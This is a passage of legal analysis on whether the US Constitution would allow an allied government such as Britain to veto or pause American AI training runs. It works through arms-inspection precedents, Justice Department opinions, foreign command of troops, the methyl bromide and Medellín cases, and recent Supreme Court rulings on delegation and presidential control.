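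The same two protections would change an allied veto more than they change an inspection. A judge could check that Britain had followed the agreed procedure before American officials stopped a run, and Britain would still have its veto. If the President could also reject Britain's decision, Britain would have only a right to be heard. Inspectors can tolerate an occasional refusal because their main job is to gather information, and even a successful inspection doesn't close a plant. The Secretariat reports what it finds, and American authorities decide whether to prosecute anyone.

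### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Foreign inspectors had already been working at a private American plant for years when Yoo wrote. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of ground-launched missiles. To check that production had stopped, each country could watch the gates of one of the other's missile plants around the clock for up to thirteen years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia, and up to thirty Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles.

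The inspectors could check vehicles leaving the plant that were big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not move freely through the workshops or order Hercules to stop making anything. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, so most senators evidently did not think it unconstitutional to post Soviet officials at an American company's gates.

The arrangement was easier to defend than the chemical inspections for two reasons. Hercules was a defence contractor that depended on government orders and had little reason to object. The two governments had also named the plant in advance, so American leaders had agreed to the choice of site. Under the chemical convention, the Secretariat later chooses the sites itself, and that discretion bothered Yoo.

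An AI agreement could follow the Utah model by listing particular data centers and letting British inspectors check what equipment goes in and out or how much power the chips use. Henkin's study, written before either treaty, suggests that this kind of inspection of business premises is usually lawful, but none of these precedents would support letting the inspectors switch the chips off.

### People who hold no federal office

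The Justice Department's position on the chemical inspectors fit within a much broader Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (May 7, 1996). The office concluded that the Appointments Clause applies only if someone has a position of employment, the position is within the federal government, and it carries significant authority under federal law. A person outside the government can therefore hold a great deal of federal power without being an officer.

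OLC used this test to approve many arrangements, including state officials carrying out federal programs, private citizens suing on the government's behalf, and arbitrators making decisions that bind federal agencies. It added that the Clause does not cover members of international bodies who do not represent the United States. On this view, a British member of an allied committee would not need a presidential appointment. The American member might need one, because OLC was confident about exempting American representatives only on temporary bodies.

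The opinion also helps supporters of a consent condition. Some lawyers had objected to laws that let a federal agency act only if a state, an Indian tribe or a private person agreed. OLC called the Appointments Clause objections to such laws "without merit" and disavowed its earlier opinions to the contrary. OLC did not mention foreign governments, but its reasoning covers them too, since a British minister, like a tribal leader, is not a federal employee.

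OLC wrote in a footnote that giving federal authority to outsiders "can raise genuine questions" under the nondelegation doctrine and the separation of powers, even when the Appointments Clause does not apply. The opinion therefore gives Britain a good answer to the Appointments Clause objection but does not resolve these more difficult questions.

The 1996 opinion also deserves less weight than a court decision because OLC can revise its own position. OLC had read the Clause more broadly in several opinions between 1987 and 1990 before changing its view in 1996. When it published the 1996 opinion in 2002, it warned that parts might no longer be adequate. Its later tests, from 2007 and 2025, still require a position in the federal government, but a future administration that disliked an allied veto could ask OLC to reconsider.

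### American troops under foreign commanders

The day after that opinion, OLC issued another about foreigners with authority over Americans. Republicans in Congress were unhappy that American soldiers had served under United Nations commanders. A House bill would have cut off money for such missions unless Congress approved them or the President both certified that the arrangement served national security and sent a report covering eleven subjects.

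In *Placing of United States Armed Forces* (1996), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that a bill restricting foreign command of American troops was unconstitutional. OLC thought that the President, as Commander in Chief, alone chooses who directs troops in the field, so Congress could not forbid a foreign commander if the President judged that a mission would go better under one. OLC also pointed to the President's role in diplomacy, since a peacekeeping mission may depend on having a commander whom the other countries accept.

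The foreign general would not be an officer of the United States. OLC explained in a footnote that foreigners who command American troops at the President's request perform "specific military functions" but hold no federal office. Its example was Ferdinand Foch, the French general under whom Woodrow Wilson placed American forces in 1918.

Foreign generals have much less independent power over American soldiers than a supporter of an allied veto might assume. This weakens the argument that if a French general may send American soldiers into battle, a British official may also switch off some computers.

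The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping*, a 2001 report for Congress, counted at least seventeen operations since 1900 in which American troops had served under foreign commanders. According to the report, a foreign commander with "operational control" may organize and direct American units for a particular mission and a limited time, but may not break up the units, promote or discipline their members, or divide their supplies. American officers stay in charge of their own soldiers. Under Clinton's 1994 directive, they could report separately to their superiors at home and refer illegal orders to them. The United States also kept the right to do whatever it thought necessary to protect its forces.

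The President keeps full command of American soldiers who serve under a foreign general. They obey the general because the President has told them to, and the President can withdraw that instruction at any time. If Britain had a binding veto, however, the President could not lawfully let the Texas run go ahead without Britain's agreement or a new act of Congress, even if the army needed the finished model.

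The two cases also involve different powers. The Constitution gives the President the job of commanding troops, and choosing a foreigner to help is one way of doing it. The power to regulate a private company's computers starts with Congress. OLC's argument that Congress may not interfere with the President's choice of commanders therefore does not support a presidential power to place American businesses under foreign regulators.

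Michael New, an Army specialist, refused to wear a United Nations patch and blue beret for a mission in Macedonia and received a bad-conduct discharge in January 1996. He argued that the chain of command was unconstitutional, but the military courts upheld his conviction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2001, which left the practice of foreign command in place without a ruling from the Court on the issue.

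Congress could model an AI agreement on the military arrangement. The President would authorize British officials to pause dangerous training runs for a fixed period, American officials would carry out the pauses, and the President could cancel any of them. Britain would have real day-to-day influence but could not count on winning a serious disagreement. For operating licences, the President's power to cancel a pause would have little practical effect unless an American official also held a working key.

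## Courts and scholars on decisions of international bodies, 2000 to 2014

No court has ruled on whether the binational trade panels are constitutional, but the D.C. Circuit considered a closely related question in a pesticide case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). An environmental group asked the court to enforce decisions that a treaty's member countries had made at their meetings. The court refused and warned that enforcing them might be unconstitutional.

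### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that the Senate approved in 1988, set a timetable for countries to phase out such chemicals. Congress wrote the treaty's terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990.

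In 1997 the member countries of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005. They made an exception for uses that they all agreed were critical, but only "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit". Congress then told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to end American production on the treaty's schedule. The agency could exempt critical uses if the exemption was "consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

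American growers therefore needed permission from an international meeting. In February 2003 the US government requested about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The member countries deadlocked that November and held a special meeting in March 2004, where they agreed on 8,942 tons. American companies could make up to 7,659 tons of this, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The countries also repeated earlier guidelines, which allowed new production only if stocks ran short and users had taken every feasible step to use less.

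EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that EPA should have subtracted the U.S. stockpile, which seemed at least as large as the year's allowance. It also said EPA should have kept the stockpile for critical users and checked again whether growers could manage with less. NRDC's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. The Clean Air Act required EPA to follow the treaty, and the treaty left exemptions to the member countries, so NRDC argued that those countries' decisions limited EPA's power.

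### The holding and the warning

The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA, holding that the countries' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. Judge A. Raymond Randolph reasoned that the treaty contained no details about the exemption, so the later decisions filled a gap rather than interpreting anything the Senate had approved. He called the treaty's clause an "agreement to agree" that produced political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

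Randolph also warned of a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, he wrote, Congress had either "delegated lawmaking authority to an international body" or let other countries help amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent. Courts try to read statutes in ways that avoid such problems, and he did so here, so the warning influenced the result. But the court did not hold that Congress cannot give such decisions legal force. A lawyer for the Texas company could quote the warning but could not claim that the point is settled.

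He illustrated his reasoning with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. That is surely right, but the example includes no statute like the Clean Air Act, in which Congress required EPA to act consistently with the Montreal Protocol.

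Senior Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but described the holding as "precise and limited". He agreed because nothing in the treaty suggested that the decisions would bind national courts and because the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous treaty term. He did not rely on the constitutional warning. He also stressed that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgment binds American courts when the United States has promised by treaty to accept it.

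Duncan Hollis, a law professor who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the ruling in "NRDC v. EPA", a post on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force. The court had assumed that a decision must be either a political commitment or enforceable in American courts. Hollis pointed out that a decision can bind the United States under international law even if no American court will enforce it. He was right that the court had overlooked this possibility, which the Supreme Court relied on two years later.

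Hollis's further fear, that EPA could now ignore the tonnage limits entirely, may be overstated. The treaty bans methyl bromide except where the member countries permit it. If they had refused the American request in 2004, the ban would have stayed in place, and a court could have enforced it without treating the refusal as a new law. EPA had stayed within the agreed tonnage, so the judges did not discuss this possibility. If this reasoning is sound, the decision is a bigger obstacle to an allied committee that writes detailed conditions for training runs than to one that only decides whether to lift a ban passed by Congress.

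### Formal adjustments to the treaty

Another part of the Clean Air Act gives international decisions legal effect more explicitly, by defining the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". These adjustments can tighten the treaty's timetables without a new vote in the Senate. If the member countries cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, provided that the majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The United States could therefore be outvoted. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to consider whether Congress could validly adopt adjustments in advance.

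John Knox, another law professor, raised the problem in a comment on Hollis's post. The treaty says that adjustments "shall be binding on all Parties", so a court could hardly call them political commitments. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, this part of the Clean Air Act has the constitutional problem the judges were trying to avoid. If that part is valid anyway, Congress can give domestic force to at least some future decisions of an international body, including ones the United States opposed.

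The 1997 ban on methyl bromide was also an adjustment, but Congress handled it more cautiously. It passed a statute that tied EPA to the treaty's timetable "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and barred the agency from moving faster. If the other countries had later moved the deadline forward, EPA could not have followed them without a new law.

For AI, Congress could give legal force in advance to whatever an allied committee adds to a list of dangerous training runs, or it could adopt the list as it stands on a particular date. The dated list is much safer constitutionally because Congress has seen everything on it. Allies would like it less, since they would have to wait for Congress whenever a new danger appeared.

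### Medellín v. Texas

The question that Edwards had set aside reached the Supreme Court in *Medellín v. Texas*. José Ernesto Medellín was on death row in Texas for murdering two teenage girls. The police had not told him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although a treaty required them to. He was one of 51 Mexican prisoners whose convictions the International Court of Justice wanted reviewed, even if they had raised the treaty violation too late under state rules.

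Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Supreme Court would not enforce the International Court of Justice's ruling in Texas because of the wording of the treaties. The agreement that sent such disputes to the international court did not specify what effect the court's judgments would have. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with those judgments, which Roberts read as a promise of later action by governments rather than an instruction to judges.

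Roberts also noted that when a country breaks that promise, the Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He reasoned that the President and the Senate had joined on the understanding that they could choose not to comply, and that automatic enforcement by judges would have taken that choice away.

President George W. Bush disagreed with the international court but wanted the United States to keep its word, so in 2005 he issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Roberts judged the memorandum by a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills. Under that framework, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Roberts put the memorandum in the weakest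 group. He explained that the Senate approves a treaty that is not self-executing on the understanding that Congress will decide whether to make it domestic law.

The government also relied on the President's power to settle claims with foreign countries. The Court replied that two centuries of practice supported that power, but that no comparable practice supported an order to reopen state criminal cases. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

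If a similarly worded treaty gave allies a veto and Britain refused, a President could not order the Texas company to stop by relying on the treaty alone. Roberts allowed a President to comply by other lawful means, so an existing statute that let the Commerce Department halt dangerous runs might be enough.

*Medellín* does not rule out giving international decisions domestic force. Roberts wrote that a treaty could do this for a tribunal's judgments "so long as the agreement is consistent with the Constitution", and that Congress could do it by statute. His example was investment disputes, where Congress has told American courts to enforce certain international arbitration awards.

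That example is weaker support for an allied veto than it appears, because the statute covers only the part of an award that requires someone to pay money. Roberts noted that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that order someone to do something or stop doing it, even against private parties. An order to end a training run would be such a judgment.

### Shipping lanes and right whales

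In July 2008, in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez*, the D.C. Circuit applied *Medellín* to a federal agency that attributed its decisions to an international body. Only about 300 North Atlantic right whales were left, and collisions with ships were their largest known cause of death. Environmental groups complained that the Coast Guard had set shipping lanes through the whales' habitat without first consulting the federal fisheries service, as the Endangered Species Act requires.

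The Coast Guard described its role as minor. It said it studied possible routes and sent the studies to the State Department, which made proposals to the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. That organization adopted the shipping lanes, and the Coast Guard only made sure they appeared in the federal regulations. On this account, no American agency had made a final decision that a court could review.

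The judges did not accept this. Congress had authorized only the Coast Guard to designate shipping lanes, and the treaty behind the maritime organization's role was not self-executing. The Coast Guard had also used its own judgment, since it held public consultations and had to weigh factors such as safety, the environment and economic effects.

Chief Judge David Sentelle added that even if the Coast Guard had delegated its decisions to the maritime organization, the delegation would have been unlawful without evidence that Congress intended it. He took this rule from *U.S. Telecom*, the 2004 telephone case. Without the rule, people harmed by a badly placed shipping lane could not sue, because the American laws that let them challenge an agency do not apply to an international organization.

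The court did not need this last point to decide the case, because it had found that the Coast Guard made the decisions itself. The point is still a clear warning to any administration that wants to adopt an allied veto without Congress. The Commerce Department could not shut down the Texas company's run and then tell a judge that the British government had made the decision.

Congress could change that by passing a statute that made Britain's refusal final. The company could still sue the Commerce Department, but the judge could review little beyond whether Britain had refused and whether American officials had followed the required steps. The D.C. Circuit was worried about losing judicial review by accident, and it did not say whether Congress may deliberately give it up.

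### Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's unborn child. Over several months she spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the chemicals, but once burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

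In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to reverse Bond's conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six that the federal chemical weapons statute did not cover what she had done. States normally prosecute minor assaults, he reasoned, so the Court needed a clear sign that Congress meant to make this one a federal crime. It found none, partly because people would not ordinarily call the chemicals Bond used a chemical weapon.

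The other three justices thought the statute plainly covered her, so they had to consider the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have abandoned the rule in *Missouri v. Holland* that a valid treaty lets Congress pass laws it could not otherwise pass. In his view, Congress may help the President make treaties but needs some other constitutional power to carry them out.

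Thomas wrote a separate opinion that Scalia joined in full and Justice Samuel Alito joined in large part. He argued that a treaty must concern relations with other countries and cannot regulate purely domestic matters. Alito added that the treaty power covers only matters of "legitimate international concern".

Scalia's argument would make little difference to the Texas company, since Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce. The prosecutors in *Bond* had given up the commerce argument, which is why the case depended on the treaty. The limits that Thomas and Alito proposed are more relevant because they apply to the treaty itself. A model that could help someone attack a foreign city would surely count as an international concern. A treaty that let Britain refuse any large run, even one for a weather-forecasting model, would be easier to challenge.

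Only three justices supported these limits, and none of them discussed whether a treaty may let a foreign government make decisions about Americans. Roberts's approach is more likely to matter in practice. If a statute left any doubt about whether Britain could stop a purely commercial run, a court following *Bond* might well decide that Britain could not. The drafters of an allied veto would therefore have to spell out that power, which would make it harder for judges to avoid the constitutional question.

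### Whether a clear statute is enough

Before the courts adopted this caution, two law professors had recommended something similar. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that judges should presume that an international body's decisions have no domestic force until Congress implements them. Julian Ku, whose work the court cited in the methyl bromide case, wanted a stronger presumption. According to *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, he holds that international organizations lack democratic legitimacy and that the federal government cannot give them its own through a constitutionally doubtful delegation.

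Bradley's presumption works well when Congress considers each decision after an international body has made it. It is less helpful when a single statute gives effect to every future decision, as the Clean Air Act does for adjustments. Congress has then implemented the agreement, but perhaps no American official has approved the decision that affects a particular company. A consent condition for training runs would work the same way. Under the presumption, a judge would look for a clear statute, which Congress could easily write, but the judge would still have to decide whether Congress had the power to pass it.

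In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* (2009), John McGinnis, a professor at Northwestern University, thought that *Medellín* was already an attempt to control delegation. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had often enforced treaties that said nothing explicit about domestic effect, and had also let presidents override state law to settle foreign claims. He thought *Medellín* differed because an international body had made the decision, so the President could blame that body for the result.

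This is a plausible explanation of the justices' unease, but they didn't give it as their reason. Roberts denied that a treaty needs "talismanic words" to be self-executing, and presented his opinion as ordinary treaty interpretation.

### Accountability

Like Yoo, McGinnis worried that international officials escape the controls that the President and Congress have over American agencies. The President may be able to withdraw from a treaty, but McGinnis called that power "a blunderbuss rather than a scalpel". He compared it to a power to cancel the entire Clean Air Act without the power to fire the head of the EPA. A President in that position would put up with many bad decisions before cancelling the act.

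He also argued that Congress may make a President's power depend on an event but not on the approval of outsiders. On this view, Congress could let the President rescue failing companies if interest rates rose above a certain level, but could not require the presidents of certain banks to agree first. This states the law too broadly. He cited only *Carter Coal*, and since that decision courts have upheld statutes that required the consent of tobacco growers or a state governor.

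His reason for the distinction is better than the rule he drew from it. Interest rates rise whatever Congress does, but the bankers' approval matters only because an American law makes it matter. The same would be true of Britain's refusal. A defender who treats that refusal as just another event, like France's change of policy in *The Brig Aurora*, has to answer this argument.

In a long 2004 defense of international delegation, Edward Swaine argued that delegation serves one of the Constitution's purposes because it restrains the federal government by spreading power out. His argument has some appeal for AI, since an administration racing a rival country might approve a dangerous training run that a more cautious ally would stop.

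McGinnis replied that international agreements usually concentrate power, because they stop countries from competing by adopting different rules. He added that the Constitution does not favor spreading power regardless of how much that harms the quality of decisions. Swaine's argument also fits poorly with the Constitution's own checks on the President. Those checks come from Congress, the courts and the states, and American voters choose the people who run these institutions or the people who appoint them. None of the courts in these cases adopted Swaine's argument, though the D.C. Circuit cited his article as one side of an open debate.

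*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a student paper, argued that courts should treat foreign and domestic delegations alike, which in practice would mean approving nearly all of them. It reasoned that voters can punish politicians who give power to a bad international body, and that Congress can refuse to create one it expects to act badly. It also argued that being able to make binding promises gives a country more choices, as being able to sign contracts does for a person, and that stricter rules might weaken American negotiators and wreck useful agreements.

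### One foreign government instead of many

The student author argued in part that the President could veto any decision the United States disliked, because every country had to agree to a methyl bromide exemption. But methyl bromide was banned without an exemption, so the United States could use its vote to block other countries' exemptions but could not secure one for American growers if any other country refused. In this respect the Montreal Protocol was closer to an allied veto than the student author recognized.

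The growers still had some protection that the Texas company would lack, because the countries bargained over everyone's exemptions together. A country that treated American farmers harshly could expect the same treatment in return. A single British official considering one American company's run would not face that pressure unless the agreement gave Washington an equal power over runs in Britain.

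The student author also thought that international organizations would restrain themselves for fear of losing important members. Britain would similarly be careful because it would not want the United States to leave the agreement. But an organization may collapse if its largest member leaves, whereas the British government would carry on and might have domestic AI companies that were glad to see an American rival delayed.

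Some of the objections are weaker when the foreign authority is a single democratic ally. McGinnis worried that authoritarian governments influence international bodies, and that Americans know little about what goes on inside them. Neither concern applies strongly to a British minister who announces a refusal in public. Americans would know whom to blame, but they still could not vote against that minister. McGinnis also acknowledged that an international body drawing on many countries is harder for one interest group to dominate. A single ministry lacks that advantage because lobbyists have to persuade only that ministry.

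The argument about binding promises applies best to AI, since Britain might limit its own AI companies only if it could rely on the United States to limit American ones. But this argument conflicts with the claim that delegation is harmless because Washington stays in control. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* acknowledges the tension in a footnote and suggests that a country can keep some control and still make a credible promise. That is possible for an agreement that covers many small decisions, but much harder for a veto over a particular training run, because either the President can let the run go ahead or Britain can stop it.

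The student author also answered the complaint about presidential control by pointing to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Courts had long allowed these agencies to exercise federal power even though the President could not freely dismiss their members, so it seemed inconsistent to demand more control over international bodies. The argument was good in 2012 but lost most of its force in June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal.

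## The Supreme Court on presidential control and delegation, 2015 to 2026

The FTC ruling came at the end of a decade in which the Supreme Court repeatedly considered which officials must answer to the President. None of these cases involved a foreign government, so applying them to an allied veto takes an extra step of reasoning. But a judge in Texas would probably consult them before the older decisions about coal mines and casinos.

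### A final say for patent judges

Arthrex, which makes surgical equipment, lost a patent when three administrative patent judges ruled it invalid in a dispute with a rival. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges, who work for the patent office in the Commerce Department. Nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse their decision, although a court could on appeal.

In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), five justices held that the Appointments Clause did not allow patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce to issue decisions that no superior in the executive branch could correct. The Secretary could appoint them only as inferior officers, so they needed a superior with that power. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that only someone nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate may make the executive branch's final decision in such a case, because otherwise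 the public could not trace a bad decision back to the President.

The Court solved the problem by letting the director of the patent office, a Senate-confirmed officer, review the judges' decisions. The director needed the power to review every decision but did not have to review them all.

This rule would apply to a permanent allied committee through its American member. If the committee could stop the Texas run and nobody in Washington could reverse its vote, the American member would probably need Senate confirmation, which is easy enough to arrange. There is no equivalent step for the British member. Giving the Secretary of Commerce a power of review would help, but it would turn Britain's veto into advice, because the Secretary could overrule Britain to let a particular run go ahead. The advice might still be very influential, since *Arthrex* would let the Secretary leave nearly every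 British refusal in place.

### Inside or outside the government

The rule in *Arthrex* applies only to officers of the United States. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) defined a federal office largely by its power, asking whether a continuing position carried part of the federal government's sovereign authority, such as the power to bind private people or the government itself. OLC also criticised its own 1996 opinion for concluding that the Appointments Clause does not cover people who are not federal employees. The Texas company's lawyers would favour the 2007 definition, because a British official who can stop a training run plainly has power over a private business.

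The January 2025 opinion makes the official's place in the government part of the first question. OLC played down the change and described its 1996 and 2007 opinions as largely consistent, with some reason, because the 2007 opinion also recognised that a body's relationship to the federal government matters. But the new order of questions matters in practice, because a British minister now falls outside the Clause without any need to consider the minister's powers.

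OLC takes its test for whether an organization is part of the government from lawsuits over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that it still had to respect free speech, because the government had created it for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court used similar reasoning to treat Amtrak as part of the government in a dispute over the separation of powers.

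Neither case involved a body that several countries set up together. If the United States appointed one of the four members of an allied committee, it would not control the committee the way it controls Amtrak. If it appointed most of them, the committee might count as part of the federal government, and its foreign members might then also need appointments under Article II.

A federal law gave Amtrak a share in writing performance standards that affected freight railroads, which compete with it for use of the tracks. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process, despite Amtrak's official status, because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the outcome. The decision weakens the argument that a British ministry is safe from the *Carter Coal* objection simply because it is a public body. That argument would be especially weak if the British government owned part of an AI company.

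In the 2025 opinion, OLC also sees no Appointments Clause problem if Congress adds some federal authority to a job that a state has already created, as long as the added duties don't make the state official "primarily federal". OLC drew this limit from a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court held that members of a financial oversight board in Puerto Rico were not officers of the United States because their work was mainly local.

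The same reasoning might favour a British regulator that mostly supervises British AI companies and also has some authority over American training runs. A London office that existed only to make decisions under an American statute would be harder to defend. This is an analogy, since OLC did not discuss foreign officials.

OLC issued the opinion on January 16, 2025, four days before the Biden administration left office. It is unclear whether OLC under President Trump still follows it. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have suggested a broader definition of officer that would cover every federal civil official with a continuing duty under a statute. Because that definition also refers to federal officials, it would not clearly include a British minister.

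### The President's control over people who carry out the law

If a court agrees that the British minister is not an officer, the Texas company can argue that a person completely outside the President's control is carrying out an American law. The best support for this argument is *Printz v. United States* (1997), the case about local police and background checks on gun buyers.

Justice Scalia's majority opinion mainly held that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal program. He also reasoned that the Constitution makes the President responsible for carrying out federal law, while Congress had given the work to thousands of local officers without meaningful presidential control. Scalia doubted that the President could control these officers without the power to appoint and remove them. He argued that Congress could weaken the President if it were free to use state officers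 instead of federal ones.

To avoid the Appointments Clause, supporters of an allied veto have to stress that the British minister holds no American office and takes no orders from Washington. But those same facts strengthen the objection from *Printz*.

Unlike the police in *Printz*, who had no choice, Britain would have volunteered. The 2025 opinion notes that the founders expected states to let their officials help the federal government, and that early Congresses used those officials. Voluntary cooperation removes the objection that Congress is ordering another government around, but it gives the President no more control. Still, state officials administer many federal programs without answering to the President, so courts have evidently not applied Scalia's second reason fully.

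A better reply comes from the Wisconsin casino case, in which the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a governor who withholds consent is not carrying out federal law. That reasoning would support Britain's authority if Congress had banned large training runs and required British consent to lift the ban. It would be much less convincing if Britain ordered American officials to close a data center, or switched off the chips by refusing to renew their operating licences.

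### The telephone subsidy case

The Supreme Court again considered the government's use of outsiders in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Under a 1996 law, telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission sets the percentage of revenue that companies pay, which was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022.

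The FCC leaves the fund's daily work to a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company. The nonprofit forecasts the fund's expenses, adds up the companies' revenue estimates and sends the figures to the FCC. The FCC can revise them before it publishes the rate. It then has 14 days to make further changes, after which the rate counts as approved under the rules.

The group Consumers' Research challenged the scheme, and the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi sided with the group. The court reasoned that Congress had given the FCC a great deal of freedom and the FCC had passed some of it to the nonprofit. It thought this combination was unlawful even if each step was lawful on its own.

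The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. The FCC may subsidise a service only if most residential customers already have it, people can afford it, and it is essential to education, health or safety. Congress had also called for an "evolving" level of service, and Kagan accepted that the details could change with technology. That reasoning would help an AI statute, because Congress could hardly predict which training runs will be dangerous in ten years.

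The Supreme Court also approved the nonprofit's role because the FCC remained in charge. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget, and FCC rules bar the nonprofit from making policy. Kagan relied on *Adkins*, the 1940 coal case, for the rule that private parties may make recommendations if an agency keeps the power to decide.

Congress could use the 14-day rule as a model. Britain would recommend that the Commerce Department stop the Texas run, and the recommendation would take effect in two weeks unless Commerce rejected it. Together with *Arthrex*, the decision suggests that an American official need not actively approve every outside recommendation, as long as the official can overrule it. But the nonprofit works for the FCC and mostly supplies forecasts. Britain would be judging safety and foreign policy, and Commerce could not appoint British ministers or cut their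 budget. A court might therefore want better evidence that Commerce had considered a British recommendation.

Kagan also rejected the appeals court's argument that two lawful steps could be unlawful in combination. She explained that one rule stops Congress from letting an agency legislate and the other stops "non-governmental entities" from governing, so a law that comes close to breaking one is no more vulnerable for also coming close to breaking the other. Supporters of an AI agreement could use this reasoning if Congress gave Commerce a loose safety standard and Britain a modest advisory role. Her wording does not settle how courts should treat a foreign government, which is a governmental entity but not part of the American government.

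Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation. If other justices agreed, the argument against an allied veto would depend more on presidential control.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought Congress had in effect let the FCC raise taxes without a real limit. In his reading, the FCC only had to consider the criteria for a subsidised service and could trade one against another. He also said the fund's spending had nearly doubled since 1998, adjusted for inflation. Kagan replied that 1998 was a misleading starting point because some of the programs were just beginning then, and that spending had been roughly constant since 1999. Gorsuch's approach would make it harder to give Commerce an open-ended power over training runs, even if Britain had no role.

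### Tariffs and foreign affairs

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion in the subsidy case but wrote separately that limits on delegation should play a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, where the President already has constitutional responsibilities. The leading example is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court upheld a resolution that let the President ban arms sales to two South American countries at war. Defenders of an allied veto would probably cite Kavanaugh's opinion, because such a veto is partly a matter of foreign policy.

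Eight months later the Court divided over a related question in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports during certain emergencies. The duty on most imports was at least 10 percent, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent.

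Six justices held that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The law lists many things a President may do, such as blocking transactions and prohibiting imports, but it does not mention duties. The majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. This part of the decision concerns the meaning of the emergency law and does not decide how much power Congress may delegate.

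Of the six, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an official who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. They found no exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and that a tariff's effect on other countries does not make Congress more likely to give up that power in vague language. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case.

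Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He would have upheld the tariffs and thought the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may delegate power over foreign trade much more freely than power over people's lives, liberty and property at home. Even under that view, a ban on training a model in Texas looks more like domestic regulation than like a duty on imports.

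The leeway Kavanaugh described probably would not help Britain, because it exists on account of the President's own constitutional responsibilities, and Britain has none. In the subsidy case, Kavanaugh was also uneasy about broad delegations to agencies the President does not control, and the President would have even less control over a British ministry. Kavanaugh's approach would be more useful for a law that let the President stop dangerous runs after hearing from Britain, or choose which allies to consult.

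The tariff case also makes it risky to base an allied veto on an existing statute. The emergency law, which an administration might cite to enforce British decisions, grants power to regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It would not obviously cover an American company using its own chips. At least three justices would also want clear words from Congress before finding such an important power in an old statute.

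### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and protects consumers. He did not accuse them of doing anything wrong, although a 1914 law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back.

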